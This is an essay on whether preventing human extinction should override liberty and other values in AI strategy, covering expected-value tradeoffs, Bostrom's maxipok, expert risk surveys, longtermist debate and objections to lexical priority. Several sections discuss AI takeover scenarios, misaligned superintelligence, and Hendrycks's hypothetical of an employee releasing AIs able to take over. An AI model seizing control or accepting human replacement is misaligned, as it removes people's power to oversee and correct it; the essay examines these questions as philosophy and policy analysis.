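# Should preventing human extinction override every other goal in AI strategy?

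## What it means to put survival before every other value

Artificial intelligence (AI) strategy covers the choices governments, companies and researchers make about which systems to build, how fast, and under whose control. Some of these choices require trading safety against other values. Suppose the world's governments could create an inspectorate to stop anyone from building an AI that could kill everyone. It would have the right to read all electronic communication and enter any building that holds powerful computers. Experts estimate that it would lower the chance of human extinction this century from 10% to 9%. But nobody could ever abolish it, and everyone born afterwards would have less privacy and less freedom to dissent. Should the governments create it?

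Some people would put survival first without further calculation, because the dead have no freedom. Others would answer that this reasoning excuses any tyranny for even the slightest gain in safety. That extreme case is artificial, but the conflict between survival and liberty is real. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on ways AI could kill everyone, the remedies mostly appear to require choosing how much liberty to trade for security, for AI systems as well as people. Somebody must also hold the power to prevent such an event, whether one central body or many scattered ones.

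### The basic terms

Extinction means the death of all human beings. Existential catastrophe is a wider term. Its usual definition comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a good future. Bostrom distinguishes four classes of existential catastrophe: humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach the height of its technology in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects later. An inescapable tyranny can therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) adds a case in which an AI takes permanent control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as humans now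 conserve giant pandas.

The AI in that case is a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks and pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) explains alignment as the problem of matching a model's behavior and apparent objectives to what humans want. Researchers who worry about extinction fear that alignment will fail in systems too capable for anyone to control.

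The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a free future, worth 100 units, and a 10% chance of leading to extinction, worth 0, its expected value is 90. These probabilities are degrees of belief, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Bostrom compares the situation to standing in front of a cave that may hold a hungry lion. For someone who cannot tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe even if it is empty.

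Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of our present actions, or even the most important. MacAskill and Assadi use "strong longtermism" for the version that puts these effects first in today's most important decisions. Longtermists have an obvious reason to fear extinction, since it would end all present lives and prevent all later ones. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of later lives is 10<sup>16</sup>.

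### Four claims behind one slogan

A person who says that survival comes first may mean any of these:

- Survival has strict priority. Any gain in the chance of survival, however small, beats any gain in anything else. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, after the dictionary, where a word in B never comes before a word in A, whatever its later letters are.
- Survival has overwhelming weight. Other values count and could in principle win, but survival counts for so much that they almost never do.
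- Survival first is a useful rule of thumb. It saves people from working out every consequence, and they should drop it when a case looks exceptional.
- Survival is one priority among several. It competes with freedom, justice and the relief of present suffering, and sometimes it loses.

The inspectorate example shows how these claims differ. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and losing freedom subtracts 5 units if humanity survives. Someone who gives survival overwhelming weight might value a free, surviving humanity at 10,000 units, while someone who treats survival as one priority among several might value it at 100. At 100 units, the inspectorate changes a 90% chance of 100 into a 91% chance of 95, so expected value falls from 90 to 86.45. At 10,000 units, it changes a 90% chance of 10,000 into a 91% chance of 9,995, so expected value rises from 9,000 to 9,095.45. The table adds a more effective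 inspectorate and a much less effective one, with the change in expected value in brackets.

| Chance of extinction falls from 10% to | Strict priority | Overwhelming weight (10,000 units) | One priority among several (100 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Found it | Found it (+495.25) | Found it (+0.25) |
| 9% | Found it | Found it (+95.45) | Refuse (−3.55) |
| 9.99% | Found it | Refuse (−3.50) | Refuse (−4.49) |

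The rule of thumb has no column because it has no number attached. Someone who uses it starts with the answer "found it" in every row, then looks for signs that the rule is giving the wrong answer. A permanent loss of freedom for everyone is about as clear a sign as there could be, so that person should set the rule aside and do the calculation.

Strict priority and overwhelming weight differ only in the bottom row, and the difference shrinks as the weight grows. With a weight of 10,000 units, the inspectorate is worth founding if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.045 percentage points. With a weight of 10 million units, a reduction of less than one in two million is enough. Nobody can estimate a policy's effect on extinction risk that precisely, so in practice an adviser who gives survival a very heavy weight would recommend the same things as one who gives it strict priority.

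This result assumes that the loss of freedom removes 5 units of value no matter how much the future is worth. A permanent loss might instead remove 5% of all later value. In that case, a more valuable future increases the loss along with the benefit, and the inspectorate that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% is a mistake at any weight. Possible losses of this kind are central to MacAskill and Assadi's case against focusing exclusively on existential risk.

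### Where the best-known statements stand

The usual reference point is Bostrom's maxipok rule: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome.'" He counts an outcome as OK if it involves no existential catastrophe. Bostrom writes that there are other moral ends and that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, not "a principle of absolute validity". Taken alone, though, the formula looks like strict priority, since it includes nothing but a probability.

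Bostrom also limits maxipok to people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind, as a guide to where their effort does the most good. Deciding where to give money or spend a career is very different from deciding what a government may force on its citizens, and an argument that settles the first question may do little to settle the second. He is bolder about the size of the stakes, and holds that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for such people, which gives it overwhelming weight. MacAskill and Assadi quote a stronger line from one of Bostrom's earlier essays, in which reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four". But there he is drawing out what follows for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk. The ranking comes from an expected-value calculation, so it would change if the numbers did.

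Maxipok is a rule for avoiding existential catastrophe, which can happen even if humanity survives. If the inspectorate became an inescapable tyranny that destroyed most of humanity's potential, founding it would count as a failure under Bostrom's own rule. The difficult cases are permanent losses of freedom that leave most of that potential intact.

The best-known public statement is much milder. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computing, joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing a single sentence that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside" other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). This makes it one priority among several, and compares it only with other dangers. The signatories took no position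 on how much liberty is worth giving up to reduce any of these risks, so someone who cites them to defend the inspectorate is claiming more than they signed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting the development of advanced AI, published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in *TIME* in March 2023. He wanted governments to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also argued that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs, the computations that produce new models. Although this wording suggests strict priority, his position may rest on ordinary expected value. Someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that a nuclear war would leave survivors, can rank the two dangers in this order by that method. Yudkowsky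 does write as if death were the default, since the most he hopes for from the policy is a chance of survival.

MacAskill and Assadi are closer to the other end. They reject maxipok in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, but say in its summary that their argument doesn't make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. They want other ways of improving the long-term future to be priorities alongside it.

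Few published authors defend strict priority, and it would be unfair to attribute it to everyone who worries about extinction. It still needs separate examination. Giving survival a very heavy weight leads to the same advice as strict priority wherever anyone can estimate a policy's effects, and a politician or campaigner who says "survival first" may get the benefit of an absolute rule while holding only a weighted one. The two positions need different answers, because one clear counterexample defeats an absolute rule, while disputing a weight requires an argument about numbers.

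### How likely extinction is

One of those numbers is the probability of extinction from AI, and people who have thought about it disagree widely. The question returned to the news on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, there and at OpenAI, another leading AI company. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his complaint was fairly specific. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he argued that private companies should not make this decision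 alone.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His personal estimate shows that a well-informed insider takes the danger very seriously, but he gave no calculation outsiders could check.

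Surveys give lower figures, mostly for different events. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for human extinction or something like it, and 10% on one wording of the question. A surplus of especially worried researchers among those who replied cannot explain the result, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. A bigger problem is that the questions covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and a respondent could think disempowerment likely but extinction very unlikely.

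Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Extinction is the extreme case of such a catastrophe, so a consistent expert must put the probability of extinction no higher, and probably a good deal lower.

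The lowest well-known figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes how the participants exchanged arguments over four stages. The two groups still ended far apart, with a median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These numbers predate ChatGPT, and a good record on short-range questions may not carry over to a question about the end of the century. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's later review of the tournament, leaves open whether short-range accuracy is linked to medium-range accuracy.

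Some sceptics give reasons rather than a numerical estimate. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. He is more afraid of people who use AI against other people. His first claim is weak, because an AI could be intelligent without caring about humans, which is what people worried about misalignment fear. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher whom Hall interviewed, declined to predict the future, but said that the incidents so far, in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests, have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start.

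Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what the hazard is. He argues that if an engineered virus or a nuclear war does the killing, its feasibility depends on facts from epidemiology or nuclear strategy that AI researchers have not established. His question is a fair one for anyone who quotes a percentage risk of extinction, though it does not show that the risk is low.

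The spread in estimates matters because the size of a risk limits how much any measure can gain by reducing it. If an inspectorate eliminated the superforecasters' entire 0.38% risk at a loss of 5 units of value, expected value would fall from 99.62 to 95 with survival worth 100 units, but rise from 9,962 to 9,995 with survival worth 10,000. People who treat survival as one priority among several therefore have to decide which estimates to accept before they can judge the inspectorate. Those who give survival overwhelming weight often do not, which is a large part of why their position attracts some people and why others distrust it.

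Benthall also asks which outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction, and a judgement of the inspectorate has to begin with what exactly must survive. The next question is whether strict priority is coherent when every outcome is uncertain. If it isn't, survival can only be given more or less weight against other values. How much weight it should get depends on what a long future adds and on what people alive today stand to gain or lose. The next step is to examine the drawbacks of each measure, including whether it fixes values permanently, and to compare how much safety mass surveillance, world government and limits on advanced AI would each add with how much liberty they would remove. It is then possible to ask when survival would not justify the sacrifices it requires, choose a rule, and test it on an actual decision.

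## Deciding what has to survive

Supporters of the inspectorate want it to protect survival, but they may not all want the same thing to survive. The debate offers at least four candidates:

- The human species. Human beings go on existing, in whatever conditions.
- Earth-originating intelligence. Intelligent life that began on Earth goes on existing, whether or not it is human. AI systems could qualify.
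- Civilization. Human beings keep up a society with its own institutions, knowledge and arts.
- The potential for a good future. The long-term future can still turn out well, whoever lives in it.

Most people who say they oppose human extinction are thinking of our species, but many futurists also count any successors we might have as human. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Torres (2025) warns that two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would like to see it replaced. Torres also separates Going Extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people object only to the process and don't consider the absence of later generations a loss.

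Bostrom uses the wider meaning. By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason why the boundaries of a biological species should match what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe, and might be very desirable. He even suggests that permanently ruling out such a change could be an existential catastrophe. So a law that kept humans as they are forever might protect the species but prevent it from reaching its potential.

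The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, argues for preserving civilization. He bases ethics in this area on commitment to the human future as a shared project, which includes justice, science, the arts, particular cultural traditions and people's hopes for their grandchildren. He cares about continuity with the past as well as how well later lives go. An AI that killed everyone and continued doing physics would preserve very little of that project.

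### Bostrom's four classes of catastrophe

The potential for a good future is the hardest of the four to define. Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into classes according to how that potential is lost. These classes depend on the concept of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly reach.

- Human extinction: humanity, in Bostrom's wide sense, dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
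- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilization might collapse for good, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or level off, for instance because a stable world regime blocks new technology.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Only a small part of the possible value comes about, and nobody can put it right. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable world with nobody there to enjoy it. In other cases the start is excellent but bound to decay.
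- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently. Bostrom thinks people today need not worry about this class, since all they can do about it is avoid the other three.

Whether humanity has gone extinct or stagnated is a question of fact. The other two classes require a judgement about what is valuable, as Bostrom acknowledges, so two people with identical forecasts can disagree about whether the outcome would be a catastrophe.

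### Three futures compared

Here are three ways the century could go. In the first, AI kills every human and spreads through space. In the second, AI takes control of the world but keeps humans alive. In the third, AI remains obedient, and a human ruler uses it to establish a permanent dictatorship.

| What has to survive | AI kills everyone and spreads through space | AI takes control and keeps humans alive | Permanent human dictatorship |
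|---|---|---|---|
| The human species | Failure | Success | Success |
| Earth-originating intelligence | Success | Success | Success |
| Civilization | Failure | Depends on whether humans still run a society of their own | Success |
| The potential for a good future | Depends on whether the AIs' lives have value | Failure, unless the AI governs well | Failure if it blocks technology forever or wastes most of the future's value |

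Giving strict priority to Earth-originating intelligence would provide no reason to prevent any of these futures. That should worry anyone who adopts Bostrom's meaning of "humanity" without the rest of his definition. He avoids the problem by also requiring that the potential for a good future survive, but how we judge the first future then depends on whether AIs have experiences and whether those are good.

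The dictatorship counts as a failure only in the bottom row, and only in some cases. If the ruler blocks technology forever, it counts as permanent stagnation however well the subjects live. If the ruler allows technology to mature, it counts as a failure only if the result is dismal, which for Bostrom means that only a small part of the possible value is achieved, so a tyranny that achieved half of it would not count.

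Some people seem to see the first future, or something close to it, as a success. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes a post of October 5, 2026 in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. Many readers took the post to mean that AI should replace humans, although Musk didn't write that humans should die.

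The table leaves out a future in which present people become posthumans, for example by uploading their minds to computers. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres points out that many technologists want this future even though they reject replacement by AI, and counts them as favoring extinction too. *Homo sapiens* would be gone if everybody made the change. But if people changed by choice and nobody died early, Torres's own distinction implies that there would be no harm in Going Extinct, and the remaining dispute would be about the value of a species. The label "extinction" fits much better if posthumans push aside people who declined to join them.

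### The dispute among longtermists

In May 2026, Michelle Hutchinson posted *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. A decade ago, longtermists mostly wanted to prevent events that would kill everyone. Many now work on dangers that would leave humans alive, especially extreme concentration of power.

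Hutchinson found some good reasons for the change. AI models understand what people want better than many had expected, so an AI with completely alien goals looks less likely. Progress has been too fast for governments to keep up, but slow enough for ambitious people to see that controlling superintelligence would be useful and to plan for it. The US federal government also seems unusually opposed to safety legislation. Still, Hutchinson was unsure how far to go along with the change. The effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade, whereas extinction seems clearly permanent, and some longtermists may just have followed the general mood.

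William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Beyond Existential Risk*, replied that AI safety is mostly not about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. He expects humans to survive in most cases where AI disempowers them, and AI to spread to the stars in essentially all of them, so he sees the question as who guides the future. He put a probability of under 1% on an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and over 50% on one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilization. He would lower the second figure if it covered only events with predictable effects, but not by enough to change the comparison.

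In reply to another commenter, MacAskill put the chance that humans would survive a loss of control to AI, at least until after 2100, at perhaps 80% or more. He estimates that current civilization needs only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so a tiny fraction of AIs caring a tiny amount would be enough to keep humans alive. Those AIs might do it out of concern or nostalgia, to keep a promise, or because they wanted humans for experiments.

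Several readers objected. One, Tristan Katz, sees quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result once humans lose control, but didn't set them out. Another, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill, but thought a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. If a takeover killed 95% of eight billion people, 400 million would still be alive and the species would have survived, so people alive today can infer very little about their own chances from MacAskill's 80% figure.

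Another reader, Jari, asked whether the figure of under 1% allowed for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) or for destructive technologies that people might invent over the next 75 years. MacAskill had covered biological catastrophe only by suggesting that if humans died out, another species capable of technology would probably evolve. Bostrom considers that "very far from certain", and even less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes, and he adds that such a species might lack the qualities we value. MacAskill gave real reasons for the AI part of his estimate, but the rest is closer to a guess, and he introduced the whole comment as a couple of quick thoughts.

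Ben Millwood questioned Hutchinson's belief that extinction is special. Preventing it this century makes a vast difference to the distant future only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there, because otherwise humanity has only postponed its end. People who expect the risk to fall that far usually point to space colonization, but colonies might preserve ideas and social structures just as well as they preserve people. This weakens the argument that only extinction can be made permanent, though it doesn't show that anything else can be.

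MacAskill also reported a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Participants ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second, and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not typical. By his rough estimate, effective altruists and AI safety researchers put ten to a hundred times as much money and labor into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power. Because participants were choosing where to add one more worker, they could think an AI takeover would be far worse than a dictatorship and still send that person to work on preventing dictatorship.

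### What the choice does to a policy

A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers combined extinction and severe disempowerment in one question, as the 2023 AI Impacts survey did. Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half of the 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of one or the other.

If a researcher answers 10%, and all of that risk comes from AI taking control, then MacAskill's estimate that the species survives in 80% of such cases implies only a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance that humans live on under AI rule. Earth-originating intelligence is in hardly any danger.

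Suppose that the inspectorate would halve the risk of AI taking control. As before, a free future is worth 100 units, failure is worth 0, and the inspectorate lowers the value of any success by 5 units. On these same assumptions, the right decision depends on what counts as failure. If only the species has to survive, the chance of success rises from 98% to 99%, but expected value falls from 98 to 94.05, so the governments should refuse to create the inspectorate. If life under AI rule also counts as failure, the chance of success rises from 90% to 95% and expected value rises from 90 to 90.25, so they should create it.

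Strict priority would hide this difference, because anyone who accepts it would found the inspectorate in both cases. But the disagreement would remain. If people had to choose between a measure that prevents more deaths and one that keeps humans in control, those who give strict priority to different goals would choose differently, and neither side could compromise.

### The charge against utilitarians

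In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, accused influential people at AI companies of caring about the wrong thing. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and give no preference to any species. If AIs could be conscious and turn energy into happiness more efficiently than people can, this view would favor giving them the resources that humans now use.

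Hendrycks supports the charge by citing terms from Bostrom's former research institute at Oxford, which sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. A future in which happy AIs inherit the universe after humans vanish would count as an hx-risk but hardly as an x-risk. He also cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which AIs with a great capacity for wellbeing get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%.

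Hendrycks calls the human share, 0.01% of the solar system's resources, a terrarium. If MacAskill's figure is right, that share would be about a billion times what civilization needs now, so its size is not really the problem. Hendrycks's better point is that someone who prefers this division may lack the control to guarantee humans even the 0.01%.

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction, but he claims that some of them might accept a risk of it. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge of everything, a utilitarian employee who thought this would deprive the universe of an enormous amount of happiness might release AIs able to take over. Hendrycks shows that such a person could reason this way, but he has no example of anyone doing it. He relies on an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that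 about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

Effective altruists answered Hendrycks in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* (2026). One wrote that the movement is concerned about extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing or suffer. Another pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted happy successors would have to solve alignment first. These are good reasons for utilitarians to oppose a takeover now, but they don't settle what a utilitarian should do once confident that the AIs would be happy, which is the case Hendrycks fears.

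Hendrycks criticizes Matthew Adelstein by name for wanting to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Adelstein had earlier attacked Hendrycks's own moral theory, Eigenism, which makes concern for others depend on how closely connected or similar they are to oneself, and gives duplicates less weight. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* (2026), Adelstein objects that if an exact copy of Earth existed elsewhere, the theory would imply that the death of everyone here was not bad. The objection weakens Hendrycks's alternative but not his warning about utilitarians.

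### When the goal becomes too broad

A supporter of "survival first" can answer the complaint about tyranny by adopting the broadest goal, which is to avoid existential catastrophe. If an inescapable tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, then this goal could require one only to prevent another such catastrophe, which removes much of the conflict between survival and liberty.

Maxipok can forbid a policy that makes human survival more likely. The original inspectorate lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that, if humanity survives, the inspectorate turns into an inescapable tyranny that destroys most of humanity's potential. The total chance of existential catastrophe is then 9% plus 3% of the remaining 91%, or about 11.7%, which is higher than the 10% without the inspectorate. Maxipok therefore forbids the inspectorate, as it would for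 any chance of tyranny above about 1.1%. This may well be the right answer, but it does not put survival first.

The broad goal can also require more than its supporters expect. Torres (2026) argues in *AI Safety, Explained* that Bostrom's concept covers any failure to reach a utopia of digital posthumans, and that never building the dangerous technologies would therefore be a catastrophe. Torres overstates the part about utopia, since Bostrom's definition refers only to desirable development, but is right about a permanent ban. A world that gave up advanced technology forever would never reach technological maturity, so it would count as stagnating. A pause would not, because Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years brief.

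Charlie Guthmann, replying to Hutchinson, made the opposite complaint, that reducing existential risk is "almost tautologically positive to the point of uselessness". Bostrom denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, because one might prevent another that was worse. Extinction and permanent stagnation also have factual definitions, so how bad they are is a meaningful question. But Guthmann's complaint is fair for flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Calling a future dismally flawed already implies that it has gone badly, and a rule against such futures doesn't help anyone recognize one.

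The worst misuse of "survival" is to switch between its meanings. A minister might defend the inspectorate by pointing to the lives it would save, then answer a question about tyranny by saying that tyranny is also a failure of survival. If tyranny counts as a failure of survival, the calculation should include the chance of it from the start. It is clearer to use "survival" to mean that human beings stay alive, and to assign separate values to AI rule, dictatorship and stagnation.

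## Testing strict priority when outcomes are uncertain

The best argument for strict priority is that every other value depends on survival. Freedom, justice and friendship all require living people, so extinction would end all of them at once. Supporters conclude that any loss of freedom is justified if it improves the chance of survival.

It is hard to dispute that survival is a precondition of everything else we value, at least if only human lives count, but it doesn't follow that preventing extinction should override every other goal. A hospital needs electricity for nearly everything it does, yet no sensible manager would dismiss all the doctors to make a power cut slightly less likely, because the power matters for the sake of the medicine. If survival matters because of what it makes possible, it is worth no more than those things, and a measure that destroys them also destroys the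 reason for adopting it. Someone who thinks that no life without freedom is worth living could also call freedom a precondition of value, and the same argument would then give both freedom and survival top priority, which is impossible.

People don't treat their own lives this way either. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) gives the example of a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Many people would make the drive even though it could end in a fatal accident. Smith also quotes a standard example from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, in which people cross the street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped, although a car might kill them. The comparison with humanity isn't perfect, because a person who dies leaves others behind and extinction leaves nobody. That is a good reason to accept only much smaller risks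 of extinction, but it doesn't justify sacrificing everything else to reduce them.

### The break-even loss

A short calculation shows how high a price is reasonable. Let p be the probability that humanity survives without a safety measure, and let q be the amount that the measure adds. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives, and count extinction as worth 0. Suppose the measure permanently removes a fraction L of the future's value. Expected value is then pV without the measure and (p + q)(1 − L)V with it. These are equal when

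L = q / (p + q)

This is the break-even loss, the largest fraction of the future's value worth giving up for the stated gain in the probability of survival.

| Chance of survival without the measure | Chance of survival with it | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 98.9% |

The top row describes the inspectorate. V has dropped out of the formula, so giving survival more weight could not justify a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value. The same loss would be acceptable if the inspectorate halved the risk of extinction.

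The break-even loss reaches 100% only when survival is impossible without the measure. In that case the precondition argument is right, and any sacrifice is worth making if it leaves the future with some value. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default, as Yudkowsky seems to, is close to the bottom row and can defend very large sacrifices without appealing to strict priority.

Some people will object that extinction should be valued below 0, because billions of people would die. If those deaths count as a loss of D, the formula becomes q(1 + D/V) / (p + q). With D at a tenth of V, the break-even loss for the inspectorate rises from 1.10% to 1.21%. Even if D were as large as V, the break-even loss would only double.

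### The strict rule and the missing ties

Strict priority replaces this calculation with two steps for ranking any options x and y:

- Prefer x to y if survival is more probable under x.
- If survival is exactly as probable under both, prefer the one that does better by all other values.

Two options almost never carry exactly the same risk of extinction. Whether a government spends a sum on schools or on roads affects who becomes a scientist, which companies prosper and how threatened other countries feel. Each of these changes the chance of extinction very slightly, and the changes are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. Experts also couldn't establish a tie by showing that neither option carries any risk. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a disaster an extremely small probability, the chance of a crucial flaw in the analysis may be much larger, and most of the real risk may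 come from that possibility.

So the rule never reaches its second step. It works like a dictionary in which every word begins with a different letter, so the later letters never affect the order. The choice between schools and roads would depend only on their effects on survival, not on education or transport.

Suppose a law would abolish all civil liberties forever and lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, from 10% to 9.9999999999%. Strict priority would require passing it, even though the lower risk would save only 0.008 lives on average among the eight billion people alive today. Maximizing expected value has its own problems with tiny probabilities of enormous value, but it would favor this law only if losing all civil liberties reduced the value of humanity's future by less than about one part in 900 billion. If that value were spread evenly over a billion years, this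 would be the value of roughly ten hours.

Strict priority depends only on whether a measure makes extinction more or less likely. A defender could answer that nobody can measure a change of one in a trillion, but the rule doesn't require knowing the size of the change. Under this rule, a minister who convinces people that a measure makes extinction slightly less likely has won the argument, however much the measure harms other goals.

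Strict priority could require free speech as absolutely as it could require tyranny, if open criticism exposes dangerous mistakes and so makes extinction slightly less likely. But freedom would then depend entirely on a guess about very small differences in extinction risk, and the rule could require abolishing it if that guess changed.

### What continuity requires

Standard decision theory has an axiom, continuity, that excludes strict priority. It requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one for certain.

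Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, survival without civil liberties 60, and extinction 0. A gamble with a 60% chance of the free future and a 40% chance of extinction then has an expected value of 60, so it is exactly as good as certain survival without liberties. Under strict priority, no gamble between the free future and extinction is exactly as good as certain survival without liberties. Even a 99.9999% chance of the free future is worse, because it includes some risk of extinction, and the free future becomes the better option only when its chance reaches 100%.

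This doesn't make the rule inconsistent. Stefánsson (2024) writes in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that a lexical rule can satisfy all the standard axioms except continuity. Smith doubts that everyone must accept continuity, since many people think a minor benefit never justifies even a tiny risk of a terrible outcome. Someone who believes in strict priority can therefore reject continuity without contradiction. The rule's recommendations are a bigger problem for them.

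### Huemer's three options

The philosopher Michael Huemer asks how an absolute rule should treat an act that only might break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, takes most of his examples from moral prohibitions, such as the rule against punishing the innocent, and finds three possible answers. For a rule against causing extinction they would be:

- Zero tolerance. The rule forbids an act if there is any chance that it causes extinction.
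- Certainty only. The rule forbids an act that is certain to cause extinction. In all other cases, large enough benefits can justify the act.
- A threshold. The rule forbids an act if the chance of extinction is above some limit, such as 1%. Below the limit, large enough benefits can justify it.

Zero tolerance for risk forbids far too much. Huemer notes that almost any act has some probability of being almost any kind of act, so a court that accepted no risk of punishing the innocent could never convict anyone. A government that accepted no risk of extinction could neither approve nor refuse a vaccine laboratory, because both choices carry some risk. Strict priority allows the government to choose by ranking options by their risk, but it brings back the problem that options almost never tie on risk, so other goals almost never affect the choice.

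If strict priority covered only threats that are certain to cause extinction, it would never apply, because no AI system, virus or war is certain to kill everyone.

A risk threshold can permit each of two projects but forbid doing both, although it sounds more sensible and is probably what many people have in mind. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of causing extinction, and two AI projects each have a 0.9% chance, independently of each other. Both would bring enormous benefits, so each is permissible whether or not the other goes ahead. But the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%, so doing both is forbidden no matter how great the benefits are.

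This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, doing both is right. The "whether or not" condition excludes acts that interfere with each other. For example, a bomb technician might defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. Cutting the red wire is then right only if she doesn't cut the blue one. The AI projects don't interfere with each other.

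Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) had already made this objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their main example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, but nobody knows whether he is causing the avalanche on purpose. Suppose a rule against killing the innocent permits the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%. If two such skiers are on separate slopes, each with an 8% chance of being innocent, the rule permits shooting each one when the shots are considered separately. But it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15%.

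### Can a threshold be saved?

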